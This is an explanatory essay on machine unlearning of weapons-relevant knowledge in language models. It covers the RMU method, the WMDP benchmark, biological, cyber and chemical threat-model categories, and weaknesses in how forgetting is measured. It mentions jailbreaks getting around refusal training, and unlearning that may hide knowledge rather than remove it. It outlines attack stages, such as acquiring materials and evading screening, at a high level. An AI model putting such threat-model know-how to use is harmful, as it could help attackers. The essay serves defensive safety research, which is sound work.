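# Defining weapons-relevant knowledge as a target for unlearning in language models

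## What unlearning needs before dangerous knowledge can be removed

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, many from the web. In doing so it learns facts and procedures from nearly every field people write about, and a small part of this knowledge could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Machine unlearning is a family of methods for altering a trained model so that it loses a chosen part of its knowledge and keeps the rest.

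*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces interest in unlearning to about 2016 and to a European Union privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data. The application to weapons is more recent. AI companies already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get around the refusals with specially constructed prompts called jailbreaks. The Center for AI Safety argued in *The WMDP Benchmark*, the announcement of a set of test questions on hazardous knowledge, that refusal training only teaches a model to withhold the knowledge, whereas unlearning removes it, so a successful jailbreak has nothing to extract. *ConceptGuard* (2026) adds the more practical reason that hazardous knowledge often enters a model through web-scale training or later training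 by third parties, where developers have limited control over the data. It treats unlearning as only a candidate remedy, because current methods may obscure the knowledge rather than delete it.

A language model's knowledge is spread across its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model is not a database, as Bogen and colleagues stress, and developers have no clean way to locate one item of knowledge and delete it. They can instead train the model further, but training requires examples, so someone has to supply documents that represent the weapons knowledge to be removed. Someone also has to supply a test, because the parameters do not show whether the knowledge has gone. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal in terms of such documents. The altered system should no longer show any knowledge or behaviour that they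 demonstrate, while its performance on unrelated tasks stays the same.

### The forget set, the retain set and the objective

The forget set, or forget corpus, is the collection of documents that represent the knowledge a model should lose. A second collection, the retain set, is used during unlearning to preserve the model's other knowledge.

*KUDA* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method of its own, states the ideal formally. If a model trained on a dataset $D$, and $D_f$ is the part to forget, the unlearned model should behave like one that a developer had retrained on $D$ without $D_f$. Retraining a large model is very expensive, so practical methods approximate the result by minimising a sum of two terms. The formula was still the standard one in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026):

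$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}$$

A loss is a number that measures how far a model is from what the trainer wants, and training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce it. The forget term falls as the model gets worse at handling the forget set. The retain term falls as the model's handling of the retain set gets closer to what the trainer wants to preserve. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much worse the trainer will let the model get on the retain set in exchange for forgetting.

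The forget and retain terms are of little use alone. Training with only the forget term can make the model worse at all text, including the forget set, because nothing preserves its other abilities. If the only term is a retain term that compares the model with its earlier self, the unaltered model already has the best possible score, so training changes nothing.

The simplest forget term is gradient ascent, which *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes as the most fundamental approach. Ordinary training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training documents, and gradient ascent lowers that probability for the documents in the forget set.

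### CUT and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the Center for AI Safety's announcement, introduced a forget term that works inside the model instead of on its output. A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer takes as its input. The method disrupts these numbers partway up the stack.

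The first version, CUT, pushed the activations on hazardous text in a novice-like direction, that is, towards the activations one would expect from a model that knows little of the subject. In the notation of the later version, its forget loss has the form

$$L_{\text{forget}}^{\text{CUT}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}} \; \frac{1}{n_x} \sum_{t \in x} \left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - s \right\|_2^2$$

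Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over documents $x$ drawn at random from the forget set $D_{\text{forget}}$. Each document has $n_x$ tokens, and $t$ is one of them. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation for that token at one chosen layer of the model under training. The target $s$ is an activation that a steering vector fixes in the novice-like direction. The double bars with the subscript and superscript 2 denote squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two activations. The loss is therefore small when the model's activations on forget documents are close to $s$, whatever the documents say.

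The published version, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning or RMU, changes only the target:

$$L_{\text{forget}}^{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}} \; \frac{1}{n_x} \sum_{t \in x} \left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c \cdot u \right\|_2^2$$

The vector $u$ is a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, rescaled to length one, drawn once and then kept fixed. The number $c$ sets the target vector's length. Li and colleagues switched to a random direction after varying parts of CUT and finding that the novice-like direction didn't matter. CUT worked because it made the activations larger, and a random target of the same length did equally well. Their explanation is that later layers have difficulty processing activations of abnormal size.

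The retain loss compares the model under training with a frozen copy of the original:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}} \; \frac{1}{n_x} \sum_{t \in x} \left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \right\|_2^2$$

$D_{\text{retain}}$ is the retain set and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the frozen copy's activation for the same token at the same layer. Any drift from the frozen activations on retain documents adds to the loss. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1,200 and $c$ to 6.5 for Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and $\alpha$ to 350 and $c$ to 300 for the larger Yi-34B, after tuning. They updated only three neighbouring layers in each model.

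Researchers disagree about whether this counts as removal. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing training data from suppressing outputs, and they count most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the altered model's activations to look for leftover knowledge, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. The team took this as a sign that the method does more than mask knowledge, but conceded that a method that changes three layers perhaps obscures knowledge more than it unlearns it.

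### The loss contains no notion of danger

Only the choice of $D_{\text{forget}}$ and $D_{\text{retain}}$ makes this procedure a safety measure. The formulas contain no term for weapons, harm or misuse. CUT's target was at least related to expertise, but RMU replaced it with random numbers without losing performance. If the forget set contained cookery books, the same code would try to remove the model's knowledge of cookery.

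Li and colleagues ran almost exactly that experiment. They assembled forget sets from openly licensed textbooks in physics, law and economics, applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, and measured the effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

| Subject of the forget set | Accuracy on that subject, before and after | Accuracy on a neighbouring subject meant to stay | Accuracy on all of MMLU |
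|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8% → 27.0% | Mathematics: 34.6% → 29.2% | 58.6% → 57.1% |
| Law | 56.7% → 27.8% | Jurisprudence: 71.3% → 37.0% | 58.6% → 54.5% |
| Economics | 60.2% → 27.3% | Econometrics: 45.6% → 41.2% | 58.6% → 55.0% |

The model's accuracy fell nearly to chance on all three subjects, none of which is dangerous. In the law run, the researchers meant to remove international and professional law and keep jurisprudence, but the model also lost about half of its accuracy on jurisprudence. Their intention affected the outcome only through the documents they chose.

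The retain set matters as much as the forget set. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the retain set defines the effective forget set, because it marks where forgetting has to stop. In their main experiments on hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a general collection of encyclopaedia text, as the retain set. RMU performed better when the two sets had clearly different content, but they acknowledge that the method then cannot separate exactly which knowledge in a field to unlearn and which to keep.

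### A test for what has gone

The questions that accompany RMU form the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. The version that Li and colleagues published at a machine-learning conference in 2024 has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, fewer than the first release. Of these, 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. The benchmark is called a proxy because its questions cover less dangerous knowledge related to the hazardous kind. It measures how much of this knowledge a model has and shows whether an unlearning method has reduced it. Biology and cybersecurity also have matching forget and retain sets. Chemistry has only questions, because Li and colleagues were unsure that the benefit of unlearning it would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

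On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, where chance is 25%. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Low WMDP scores prove little without a check of general ability like MMLU, since a ruined model also guesses at random. When Li and colleagues adapted an older method, SCRUB, to the same task, it lowered biology accuracy to 43.8% but also cut the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, from 7.33 to 1.43. With RMU, the MT-Bench score was 7.10.

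By May 2026, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) had described WMDP as a standard dataset for unlearning hazardous knowledge. So many researchers now use one consortium's choices about what counts as hazardous as their working definition, though they had no part in making those choices.

### Targets that come with the request

In privacy cases, the target is mostly defined before the engineers start, because the forget set is the data a person has asked a company to delete. Barez and colleagues regard privacy and legal compliance as the most viable use of unlearning because the task concerns specific, identifiable data points rather than a broad capability. A copyright complaint similarly names a work, but this advantage is lost when the target is an idea. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can remove a particular image of Spider-Man from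 a training set, but that the general concept of Spider-Man, like the general concept of how to make a toxic molecule, is a pattern that a model has drawn from many documents. They see no obvious way to turn the open-ended aim of removing such a concept into a task for an algorithm.

The target for unlearning is much easier to define in some software cases. Programming libraries periodically retire functions and recommend replacements, but models trained on old code keep suggesting the retired ones. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) began with 145 verified pairs of retired and current functions from eight libraries. They then had each model complete real pieces of code five times and kept an example only if the retired function appeared. This gave more than 7,000 demonstrated instances of the behaviour to remove, across three models. Biology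 has no equivalent list of retired facts, and a paper on how a virus spreads may be as useful to an attacker as to a vaccine developer.

Unlearning weapons-relevant knowledge also demands more of the method than unlearning private or copyrighted material, where the developer has the specific items to be removed. Li and colleagues did not assume access to the WMDP questions during unlearning, because they wanted methods that generalise from limited samples to a whole body of hazardous knowledge. The forget set is therefore a sample, and if it covers one route to a weapon thoroughly and another hardly at all, knowledge of the second may survive.

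### Filtering before training needs the same definition

The obvious alternative to unlearning is pretraining filtering, which removes documents containing the dangerous material from the training collection before training. Bogen and colleagues explain that filtering has one clear technical advantage, because a training collection, unlike a model, can be handled like a database, and a document that was never in it cannot have affected the parameters. Unlearning works on a model that already exists, so it is available to a developer who cannot afford to retrain.

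Filtering still requires a definition, because someone has to decide which documents to remove. Bogen and colleagues use Spider-Man to illustrate the two ways to get this wrong. A filter that deletes every copyrighted picture of the character may leave photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes. One that deletes everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue removes far more than intended. If anything, filtering depends more on the definition than unlearning does, since it requires a decision about every document in the collection, whereas unlearning starts from a sample. Even a perfect filter would not guarantee a safe model, because models generalise beyond the documents they train on. Barez and colleagues raise the same worry about unlearning, that a model may rebuild a hazardous capability by recombining harmless knowledge it retains.

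*Exclusive Unlearning* proposes a method that needs no forget set. It takes only a dataset of tasks that the model should still perform and trains the model to forget everything else. That could suit a model with a single narrow job. For a general assistant, the developer would have to list everything worth keeping, including the biology, and so would still have to decide which knowledge is too dangerous to keep.

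### What someone has to decide

Before any of these methods can run, people have to make choices that the mathematics doesn't settle. They have to pick topics, which requires a view of who might do harm and where a model would help them. They have to decide how close the documents and questions should come to the real hazard, and what less dangerous knowledge can stand in for the part that is too sensitive to use. Someone must judge individual items, and it is not obvious who is qualified or what should happen when two experts disagree. People also have to collect enough relevant documents and separate the virology a model should lose from the virology a medical student needs. Whoever finishes this work will have a sorted collection of weapons-relevant material and will have to decide who else may see it.

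## From threat models to a list of topics

A threat model describes who might do harm, by what steps, and where a language model could help them. Developers need one before they start unlearning because "weapons knowledge" is too vague to search for, and a threat model narrows it to topics with a literature, such as the history of bioweapons programmes. According to *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter account of the WMDP project, experts set out how a model's knowledge could contribute to an attack before they wrote any questions.

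*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, gives a short example of a threat model in which a small group wants to make one of the agents that US law controls most tightly. The group has about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate degree in a scientific or technical subject. The example assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such groups. A developer should therefore worry about a model that gives expert advice on technique, and the matching test has the model troubleshoot virology experiments. If the developer had assumed that the group was skilled but couldn't obtain materials, both the topic and the test would have been different.

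Li and colleagues specify much less about the attacker. For each of their three domains, they divide the route to an attack into stages and choose areas of knowledge relevant to those stages. Experts wrote the benchmark's questions about these areas. The biology forget set includes the papers the experts used to write the questions, so the threat model also determined what the models were trained to forget.

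### The biotechnology risk chain

Li and colleagues describe two ways AI could raise the biological threat. It could give more people access to existing weapons, or it could open up new areas of biology by producing new knowledge and speeding up experiments. Their risk chain begins with ideation, in which the attacker actively plans an attack. The attacker then obtains a blueprint for the agent (design), makes the agent (build), measures its properties (test), and uses the results to revise the design (learn), repeating these four steps until release.

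Six categories of questions cover parts of this chain. All six contain dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge that serves both beneficial and harmful ends.

| Category | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons and bioterrorism | Past programmes and attacks | Ideation and part of release |
| Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Published research on making existing pathogens more transmissible or virulent | Ideation |
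| Viral vector research | Engineered viruses that carry genes into cells, as in gene therapy | Ideation |
| Reverse genetics and easy editing | Reconstruction and alteration of viruses | Build |
| Expanding access | Knowledge that makes pathogens easier to obtain | Build |
| Dual-use virology | Virology with beneficial and harmful uses | No single stage |

Questions about laboratory measurements of viruses cover the test and learn steps. Li and colleagues aimed to cover every part of the chain, but they name no area for the design step.

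Choosing these areas required judgements about value as well as danger. Li and colleagues included viral vectors despite their large medical benefits, because they thought widespread public access to the knowledge was unlikely to do much good and could do harm. A gene therapy researcher who uses a commercial model might disagree. Li and colleagues considered the two build categories safe to publish because they consist mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled person can readily find online. For the same reason, removing that knowledge from a model may not hinder such a person much.

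The list also concentrates on transmissible agents, which spread from person to person and could cause a pandemic. Li and colleagues included some material on highly lethal agents that do not spread this way, such as anthrax, but they believe most of the emerging risk comes from advances in synthetic biology and bioengineering that make transmissible agents easier to obtain or modify. This focus gives less weight to cruder attacks that a small group might find easier.

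### Cybersecurity and chemistry

For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues drew on existing models of network intrusion, including one from the defence company Lockheed Martin. An attacker first gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), then finds a weakness and prepares a way to use it (weaponisation and vulnerability discovery). The attacker then launches the attack (exploitation) and keeps control of the compromised machine without alerting anyone (post-exploitation).

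The questions fall very unevenly across these stages. In WMDP's larger first release, 1,455 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions concerned weaponisation and only 21 concerned reconnaissance. Li and colleagues concentrated on weaponisation because it is often the hardest part of an attack and can take years for a valuable target. They also thought language models had high potential to help with it because it involves large amounts of unstructured data. Once someone has packaged an exploit, much less skilled attackers can use it.

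The chemistry threat model covers both chemical weapons and explosives. An attacker has to procure materials, synthesise the compound, purify it and check the result, transport the weapon, and deploy it. They also have to avoid detection by police and regulators at every stage, which rules out the usual suppliers and well-equipped laboratories and makes otherwise routine chemistry harder. Li and colleagues therefore made avoiding detection its own category, alongside categories for the physical stages and one for general knowledge of the materials.

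### What the authors left out

Li and colleagues wrote mainly about offensive knowledge. They left out most defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, because removing it could prevent beneficial uses of a model. They also added nothing on the release of potential pandemic agents beyond what the historical category contains, because that information is sensitive. They acknowledge that they could not publicly list every area of dual-use biology. After consulting outside biosecurity experts, they chose areas that show what kinds of information would be harmful for a model to spread but that, in their view, add little risk when published.

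Of these omissions, the lack of detail on release is the problem for unlearning, because a developer wants a model to lose any detailed knowledge of release but keep its knowledge of biosafety. WMDP's list contains little of either, so a developer who adopts it unchanged will leave both in the model, unless unlearning spreads from the listed subjects to related ones. The need to publish the benchmark therefore influenced which topics are targeted for unlearning. A company working in private could write a longer list, but it would have to hold more sensitive material.

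### Measuring a subject without removing it

Li and colleagues used the chemistry questions only to measure hazard, because they doubted that the benefits of unlearning the subject outweighed the drawbacks. They do not explain this doubt further, but one possible reason is that many of the questions covered general knowledge. In the first release, 130 of the 412 chemistry questions fell into this category, which they define as fundamental scientific knowledge of the materials and their properties. Much of that knowledge is probably hard to separate from ordinary chemistry.

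Applying CUT, the first version of their unlearning method, to biology and cybersecurity in the model Yi-34B lowered biology accuracy from 76.3% to 30.9%, but chemistry accuracy only from 54.4% to 50.2%. The resulting model still has nearly all of its measured chemistry knowledge, so a developer would be wrong to call it free of weapons knowledge.

The doubt about chemistry seems to apply at least as strongly to cybersecurity, which Li and colleagues did unlearn. They write that most cybersecurity knowledge has both offensive and defensive uses. Better detection of unusual network activity, for instance, could help an attacker imitate normal traffic, but it could also help a power grid operator notice an intrusion. They propose structured access, in which ordinary users get the unlearned model while approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers, get the original.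 The provider then has to verify who its customers are and what they intend.

They argue that biology is the best candidate for removal because some of its categories are primarily offensive. Their example is historical bioweapons programmes, which a model could forget without much effect on general biology or the development of countermeasures. The example is convincing, but it is the easiest of the six categories. Viral vectors and dual-use virology have many more legitimate users, and unlearning the biology set also damaged the models' knowledge of introductory virology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an association of AI developers, goes further and gives virology as a whole as an example of a potentially harmful domain that developers might unlearn, though it acknowledges that knowledge of pathogens has beneficial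 uses. The case for removing biology is therefore strongest for a narrow list of subjects and weakens as developers add to it.

### The objection that materials are the bottleneck

All of this assumes that knowledge is worth removing. A common objection is that an attacker's real difficulty is acquiring reagents (the substances an experiment consumes) and equipment. If so, removing virology knowledge from a model only takes away something the attacker could not have used anyway. Li and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks exist but give three reasons for testing knowledge.

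The bottlenecks may not last, because laboratory automation and outsourcing are advancing and community laboratories are giving more people access to equipment. This is a forecast, and Li and colleagues say only that it is unclear how far the present obstacles will remain. Still, a developer who releases a model for years of use has some reason to plan for materials becoming easier to get.

Another answer to the objection is that knowledge can help someone obtain materials. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and someone who knew the weaknesses of that screening might get material that would otherwise be out of reach. This is the most direct answer because, if it is right, knowledge and materials are not separate problems. But it justifies only part of the list. It supports removing the knowledge in WMDP's category on expanding access, which had 152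 of the 1,520 biology questions in the first release, but not research on viral vectors.

The remaining reply, from Li and colleagues, is that knowledge of more dangerous agents raises the expected damage from attempts to build a weapon, even when other bottlenecks stay in place. If $p$ is the probability that an attacker gets past every material obstacle and $H$ is the harm that follows, the expected harm is $p \times H$. Knowledge that doubles $H$ doubles the expected harm even if $p$ does not change. But if $p$ is close to zero, the doubled figure is still very small unless $H$ is enormous, so the reply fits pandemic agents much better than agents that do not spread.

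The three replies don't answer another version of the objection, which is that the obstacle may be tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down in full. *STREAM (ChemBio)* treats a lack of laboratory technique as a major barrier in its example. Li and colleagues say that their questions test some tacit knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot an experiment, but multiple-choice questions are a weak test of what someone can do at a bench. Trials in which novices do laboratory work with and without a model test this more directly.

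### Newer divisions of the biological domain

Later frameworks divide biological risk differently, and most of the additions concern what happens before and after the laboratory work. In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published a taxonomy of biological safety evaluations that divides the creation of a threat into ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. The taxonomy cites WMDP's risk chain among its sources but makes acquiring materials, the supposed bottleneck, a separate step to test. It also includes knowledge about release, which Li and colleagues mostly withheld, and amplification, the use of a model to increase an attack's social impact, for instance through an accompanying manipulation campaign.

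The taxonomy also has a domain for automated processes, where evaluations test whether a model can carry out steps of weapons development itself, rather than just know how they are done. WMDP has nothing comparable, and it is not obvious that a forget set could cover these abilities. A set of documents can represent a subject, but operating software or ordering laboratory services draws on general skills that a developer wants to keep.

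*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) starts from three criticisms of existing benchmarks, including WMDP. The first is that long lists of separate questions hide how the answers combine. A model might fail 75% of the questions, but its answers to the other 25% could together give fairly complete instructions for one task. Many questions may also depend on a single underlying ability, so one improvement could look like many.

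This criticism applies to unlearning too. The unlearned Zephyr-7B answered 31.2% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest at the chance rate of 25%, it would have known the answers to about 8% of the questions, or roughly 105. We can't tell from an average whether those questions are scattered across the six categories or concentrated in one task.

Their second criticism is that benchmarks neglect differences between attackers. A state programme might ask a model about advanced techniques, whereas a small extremist cell would ask basic questions about a simpler agent. Ackerman and colleagues think low-skilled attackers are more likely to attempt a biological attack and more likely to benefit from a model's help, and could still cause substantial harm. They consider WMDP to be aimed more at high-level threats. Their third criticism is that important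 parts of an attack are not biological, including choosing a target and avoiding detection. They also include the decision to attack, since access to a capable model could make someone more confident of success.

To build their alternative, they drafted an outline of a biological attack, which ten biosecurity experts revised into nine categories and 27 smaller elements. The same experts listed 117 tasks an attacker would carry out, including only those specific to biological weapons and likely to remain relevant for at least five years. Seven experts and eight people with little or no biological training, who were included to imitate attackers without technical skill, then wrote questions an attacker might ask. At least three people worked on each task, and five if the experts had judged that AI could help extensively with it.

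The group produced 2,991 questions, of which 1,361 remained after review. The researchers merged duplicates, set aside questions about terrorism in general, and discarded those that were easy to answer without AI. That last rule reflects their interest in uplift, which is how much better a person can complete a task with a model's help than with other resources. For WMDP's build topics, by contrast, easy availability online was a reason to consider a subject safe to include.

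| Part of an attack | Li and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum, 2024 | Ackerman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to attack and choosing a target | No category | Ideas for weapons, under ideation | 272 questions |
| Choosing or designing an agent | Three ideation categories | Ideation and design | 133 questions on choice of agent |
| Acquiring materials and equipment | Part of expanding access | Separate step | 279 questions |
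| Making and testing the agent | Reverse genetics, questions on measurement | Build | 268 questions |
| Weaponisation and release | Past programmes only | Build and release | 284 questions |
| Increasing the social impact | No category | Amplification | 30 questions |
| Avoiding detection | Evasion of purchasing controls | Part of acquisition | 95 questions |
| Automated execution of steps | No category | Separate domain | Left for later work |

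Acquisition is the largest of Ackerman and colleagues' nine categories, which suggests that they think a model could help someone obtain materials. Their framework is a pilot that covers only bacteria, while WMDP concentrates on viruses, so a developer who replaced WMDP's list with theirs would lose most of the virology.

Not all of the additional categories would make good targets for unlearning. Ackerman and colleagues designed theirs to measure risk, and they concede that a low-skilled attacker may ask the same questions as a harmless beginner. Removing the relevant knowledge would therefore make the model worse at answering beginners. Knowledge about choosing targets or escaping notice is even more general and has no body of specialist papers from which to build a forget set. For chemistry, Li and colleagues distinguished subjects worth measuring from subjects worth removing, and the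 same distinction probably applies to much of what the newer frameworks add.

*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) organises the risks by stages in an attacker's progress and adds a scale that runs from a model's refusal to its ability to support a whole harmful workflow. It criticises Ackerman and colleagues' framework for concentrating on tasks and for lacking both such a scale and a view of the whole process. The last criticism seems doubtful, because the framework's nine categories run from the decision to attack to delivery. *BioVeil MATRIX* still uses WMDP for its own comparisons, as the most standard reference among the available benchmarks.

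Any list of topics may be inadequate for systems that act through other software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents combined with specialised biological tools may have capabilities that evaluators would miss by examining either alone. Some of the relevant capability may lie in the tool, and unlearning in the language model would not remove it.

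## Precursor, neighbouring and component knowledge as stand-ins

Defining a target for unlearning requires deciding how close the questions and documents should come to the real danger, as well as which topics to cover. Publishing a test of the most dangerous knowledge would spread it, so Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. General science is the lowest, proxy knowledge is in the middle, and directly hazardous knowledge, which would help someone make or use a weapon, is the highest. The WMDP questions come from the middle level. Li and colleagues aim to measure and remove proxy knowledge, and to remove much of the directly hazardous knowledge with it, while keeping general science.

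The plan depends on the claim that a model that loses the middle level of knowledge also loses the top level. This is far from obvious, because the developer doesn't deliberately train on examples of the top level during unlearning, so any loss there would be a side effect. Li and colleagues suggest this could happen because the proxy is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the hazardous knowledge. They do not test these three relations separately.

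### How removal could carry over

Suppose a bakery wants a model to unlearn its chocolate cake recipe but won't show it to the engineers. The engineers have to work with related baking knowledge instead, and they want the model to remain useful to other cooks.

A precursor is knowledge that is normally learned before the target. A baker must be able to make a sponge before making a layer cake, so developers who want a model to lose the ability to explain layer cakes might remove its knowledge of sponges. Li and colleagues use this relation in biology, where they treat research on enhancing existing pathogens as a precursor to developing new ones. Removing the precursor removes the target only if the model relies on the precursor whenever it produces the target. People usually do, because they learn skills in order. A language model may have learned the layer cake recipe from a page that left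 out how to make the sponge, and could then recite the recipe while failing every question about sponges. The precursor may also be replaceable. Whisked eggs and baking powder both make a cake rise, so a model that has lost one technique can recommend the other. The precursor argument is strongest for weapons that don't exist yet, because a model cannot have memorised a procedure that nobody has written down and would have to work it out from what it knows.

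Neighbouring knowledge is close to the target in subject but is neither a step towards it nor a part of it. Li and colleagues rely on it in chemistry, where questions on one topic can differ widely in hazard, so they collected questions near the boundary of what they could safely publish. The bakery's equivalent is a set of recipes for other layer cakes. A baker can make the chocolate cake without knowing the lemon one, so removing the lemon recipe also removes the chocolate one only if unlearning spreads between similar subjects. It may well spread, because RMU disrupts the model's processing of text that resembles the forget set, and a chocolate cake recipe resembles a lemon one. But a bread recipe also somewhat resembles a lemon cake recipe, and nothing in the forget term stops the damage from spreading to bread.

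Neighbouring knowledge is easier to defend as a stand-in for measurement than for removal. Someone who knows forty of the bakery's recipes probably knows the forty-first, so a quiz on the forty is a fair guide to whether they know the one it leaves out. But someone who forgot the forty would not necessarily forget the forty-first. Measurement requires only that the two kinds of knowledge correlate across models, whereas removal requires that, within a single model, one depends on the other or at least shares its mechanisms. Li and colleagues did not unlearn chemistry, so they used neighbours only for measurement.

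Components are the parts that someone has to combine, such as the sponge, filling and icing of a cake. A working cyberweapon likewise requires several separate pieces of knowledge. A developer may not have to remove all of them. If a task has four necessary components and a model gets each right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four right $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of the time. Lowering its accuracy on one component to 30% reduces this to about 22%. But this calculation assumes that the user can't get the missing component elsewhere. A user who already has it, like a baker who buys ready-made icing, needs only the other three, which the model still gets right about 73% of the time. Components also tend to be useful on their own, so removing them can make the model much less helpful to ordinary users.

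### Sufficiency and selectivity

A stand-in has to meet two separate conditions. Sufficiency means that performance on the hazardous target falls with performance on the proxy. Selectivity means that benign knowledge survives. Let $P$, $H$ and $B$ be a model's accuracy on proxy, hazardous and benign questions, let $M$ be the original model and $M'$ the unlearned one, and let $c_P$ and $c_H$ be the scores that a model without the relevant knowledge would get on the first two sets. The conditions are then

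$$\text{sufficiency:} \quad P(M') \approx c_P \;\Rightarrow\; H(M') \approx c_H$$

$$\text{selectivity:} \quad B(M') \approx B(M)$$

Li and colleagues warn that a badly specified target will lead a developer to delete too little or too much knowledge.

Neither sufficiency nor selectivity implies the other. A method that ruins the model is sufficient but not selective, while one that only teaches the model to fail the published questions is selective but not sufficient. Most evaluations cannot detect the second failure, because they measure $P$ with WMDP and $B$ with MMLU but do not measure $H$. A model that had lost only the answers to the test would still score low on WMDP and high on MMLU, which is the result a developer hopes to see.

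Some researchers make this outcome more likely by training on the test itself. *EvoMU* (2026), a paper on automated search for unlearning losses, uses the WMDP biology questions as its forget set and then measures forgetting by the drop in accuracy on WMDP biology. Li and colleagues had kept the questions out of unlearning. Without that separation, a low score is evidence only that the model unlearned the examples used in training. The field has also not moved to measuring $H$. *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) still used accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, and merged the biology and cybersecurity scores into a single number, which can hide a failure in one of them.

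Removal has to carry over from the forget corpus to the proxy questions before it can carry over from the proxy to the hazard. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning without a retain set, checks the first step by looking for shared words. A question counts as a match if its correct answer contains at least one content word of seven or more characters that also occurs in the corpus. By this lenient standard, 92.9% of the biology questions match but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many matches are accidental, and *SHRED* concludes that a substantial fraction of the questions depend on knowledge from outside the corpus.

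Word matching is a crude measure that can also understate coverage, because an answer made up of a number or a short command cannot match, however well the corpus covers the subject. Some gap between corpus and questions is also expected because the corpus is only a sample. Still, a high cybersecurity score after unlearning is hard to interpret, since the method may have failed or the documents may never have covered the knowledge being tested.

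### The withheld questions

Li and colleagues ran the only direct test of whether unlearning stand-in knowledge is sufficient to remove more sensitive knowledge. While building the benchmark, they removed 122 biology questions containing information too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private test set. In the first release of the paper, they tested Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B on these questions before and after unlearning with CUT, the predecessor of RMU.

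Both models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. Unlearning reduced their accuracy on the public questions to about 30%, so their accuracy on the private questions must also have fallen most of the way to chance. Li and colleagues concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. A later version of the paper, which uses RMU, reports the test for Zephyr-7B only.

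The result is evidence against the worst possibility, that the models had merely become bad at the published questions. It is much weaker evidence about the top level of hazard. The private questions have the same authors and format as the public ones, and they were candidates for the public benchmark until a reviewer decided they were too sensitive to publish. They are probably closer to the upper edge of the proxy level than to a complete account of how to make a weapon. Testing the larger step, from proxy to hazardous knowledge, would require questions written about the hazardous knowledge from the start.

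The test also has only 122 questions, so with a true accuracy near 30%, sampling error alone could move the result by about 8 percentage points in either direction. That is precise enough to show a large fall, but not to distinguish a model that has lost everything from one that can still answer a few important questions. All the private questions are about biology, so the result is no evidence for the component relation in cybersecurity or the neighbour relation in chemistry.

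A more serious weakness is that a method that damages a whole field would pass the test. The unlearned Zephyr-7B also lost its knowledge of introductory virology, so its failure on the private questions may have had little to do with the relation between proxy and hazard. Li and colleagues could have checked this with harmless questions from the same field, matched to the private ones in difficulty. Failing only the private questions would indicate that the method had removed the hazardous knowledge specifically, while failing both sets would indicate that the model had lost the subject. Outsiders cannot run this check or repeat the original test because they don't have the private questions.

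### Longest answers and other shortcuts

In 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found a problem with the public questions too. For *Deep Ignorance*, they trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats, then used WMDP's biology questions to see what the models had failed to learn. They found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, without any knowledge of biology. This is probably because question writers often qualify the correct answer carefully and keep the wrong ones shorter.

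Language models can find such patterns too. O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the four options without the question, and the models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, about twice chance. The top scorer, Llama 3.3, has a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. All three models answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 179, so they were probably responding to many of the same clues.

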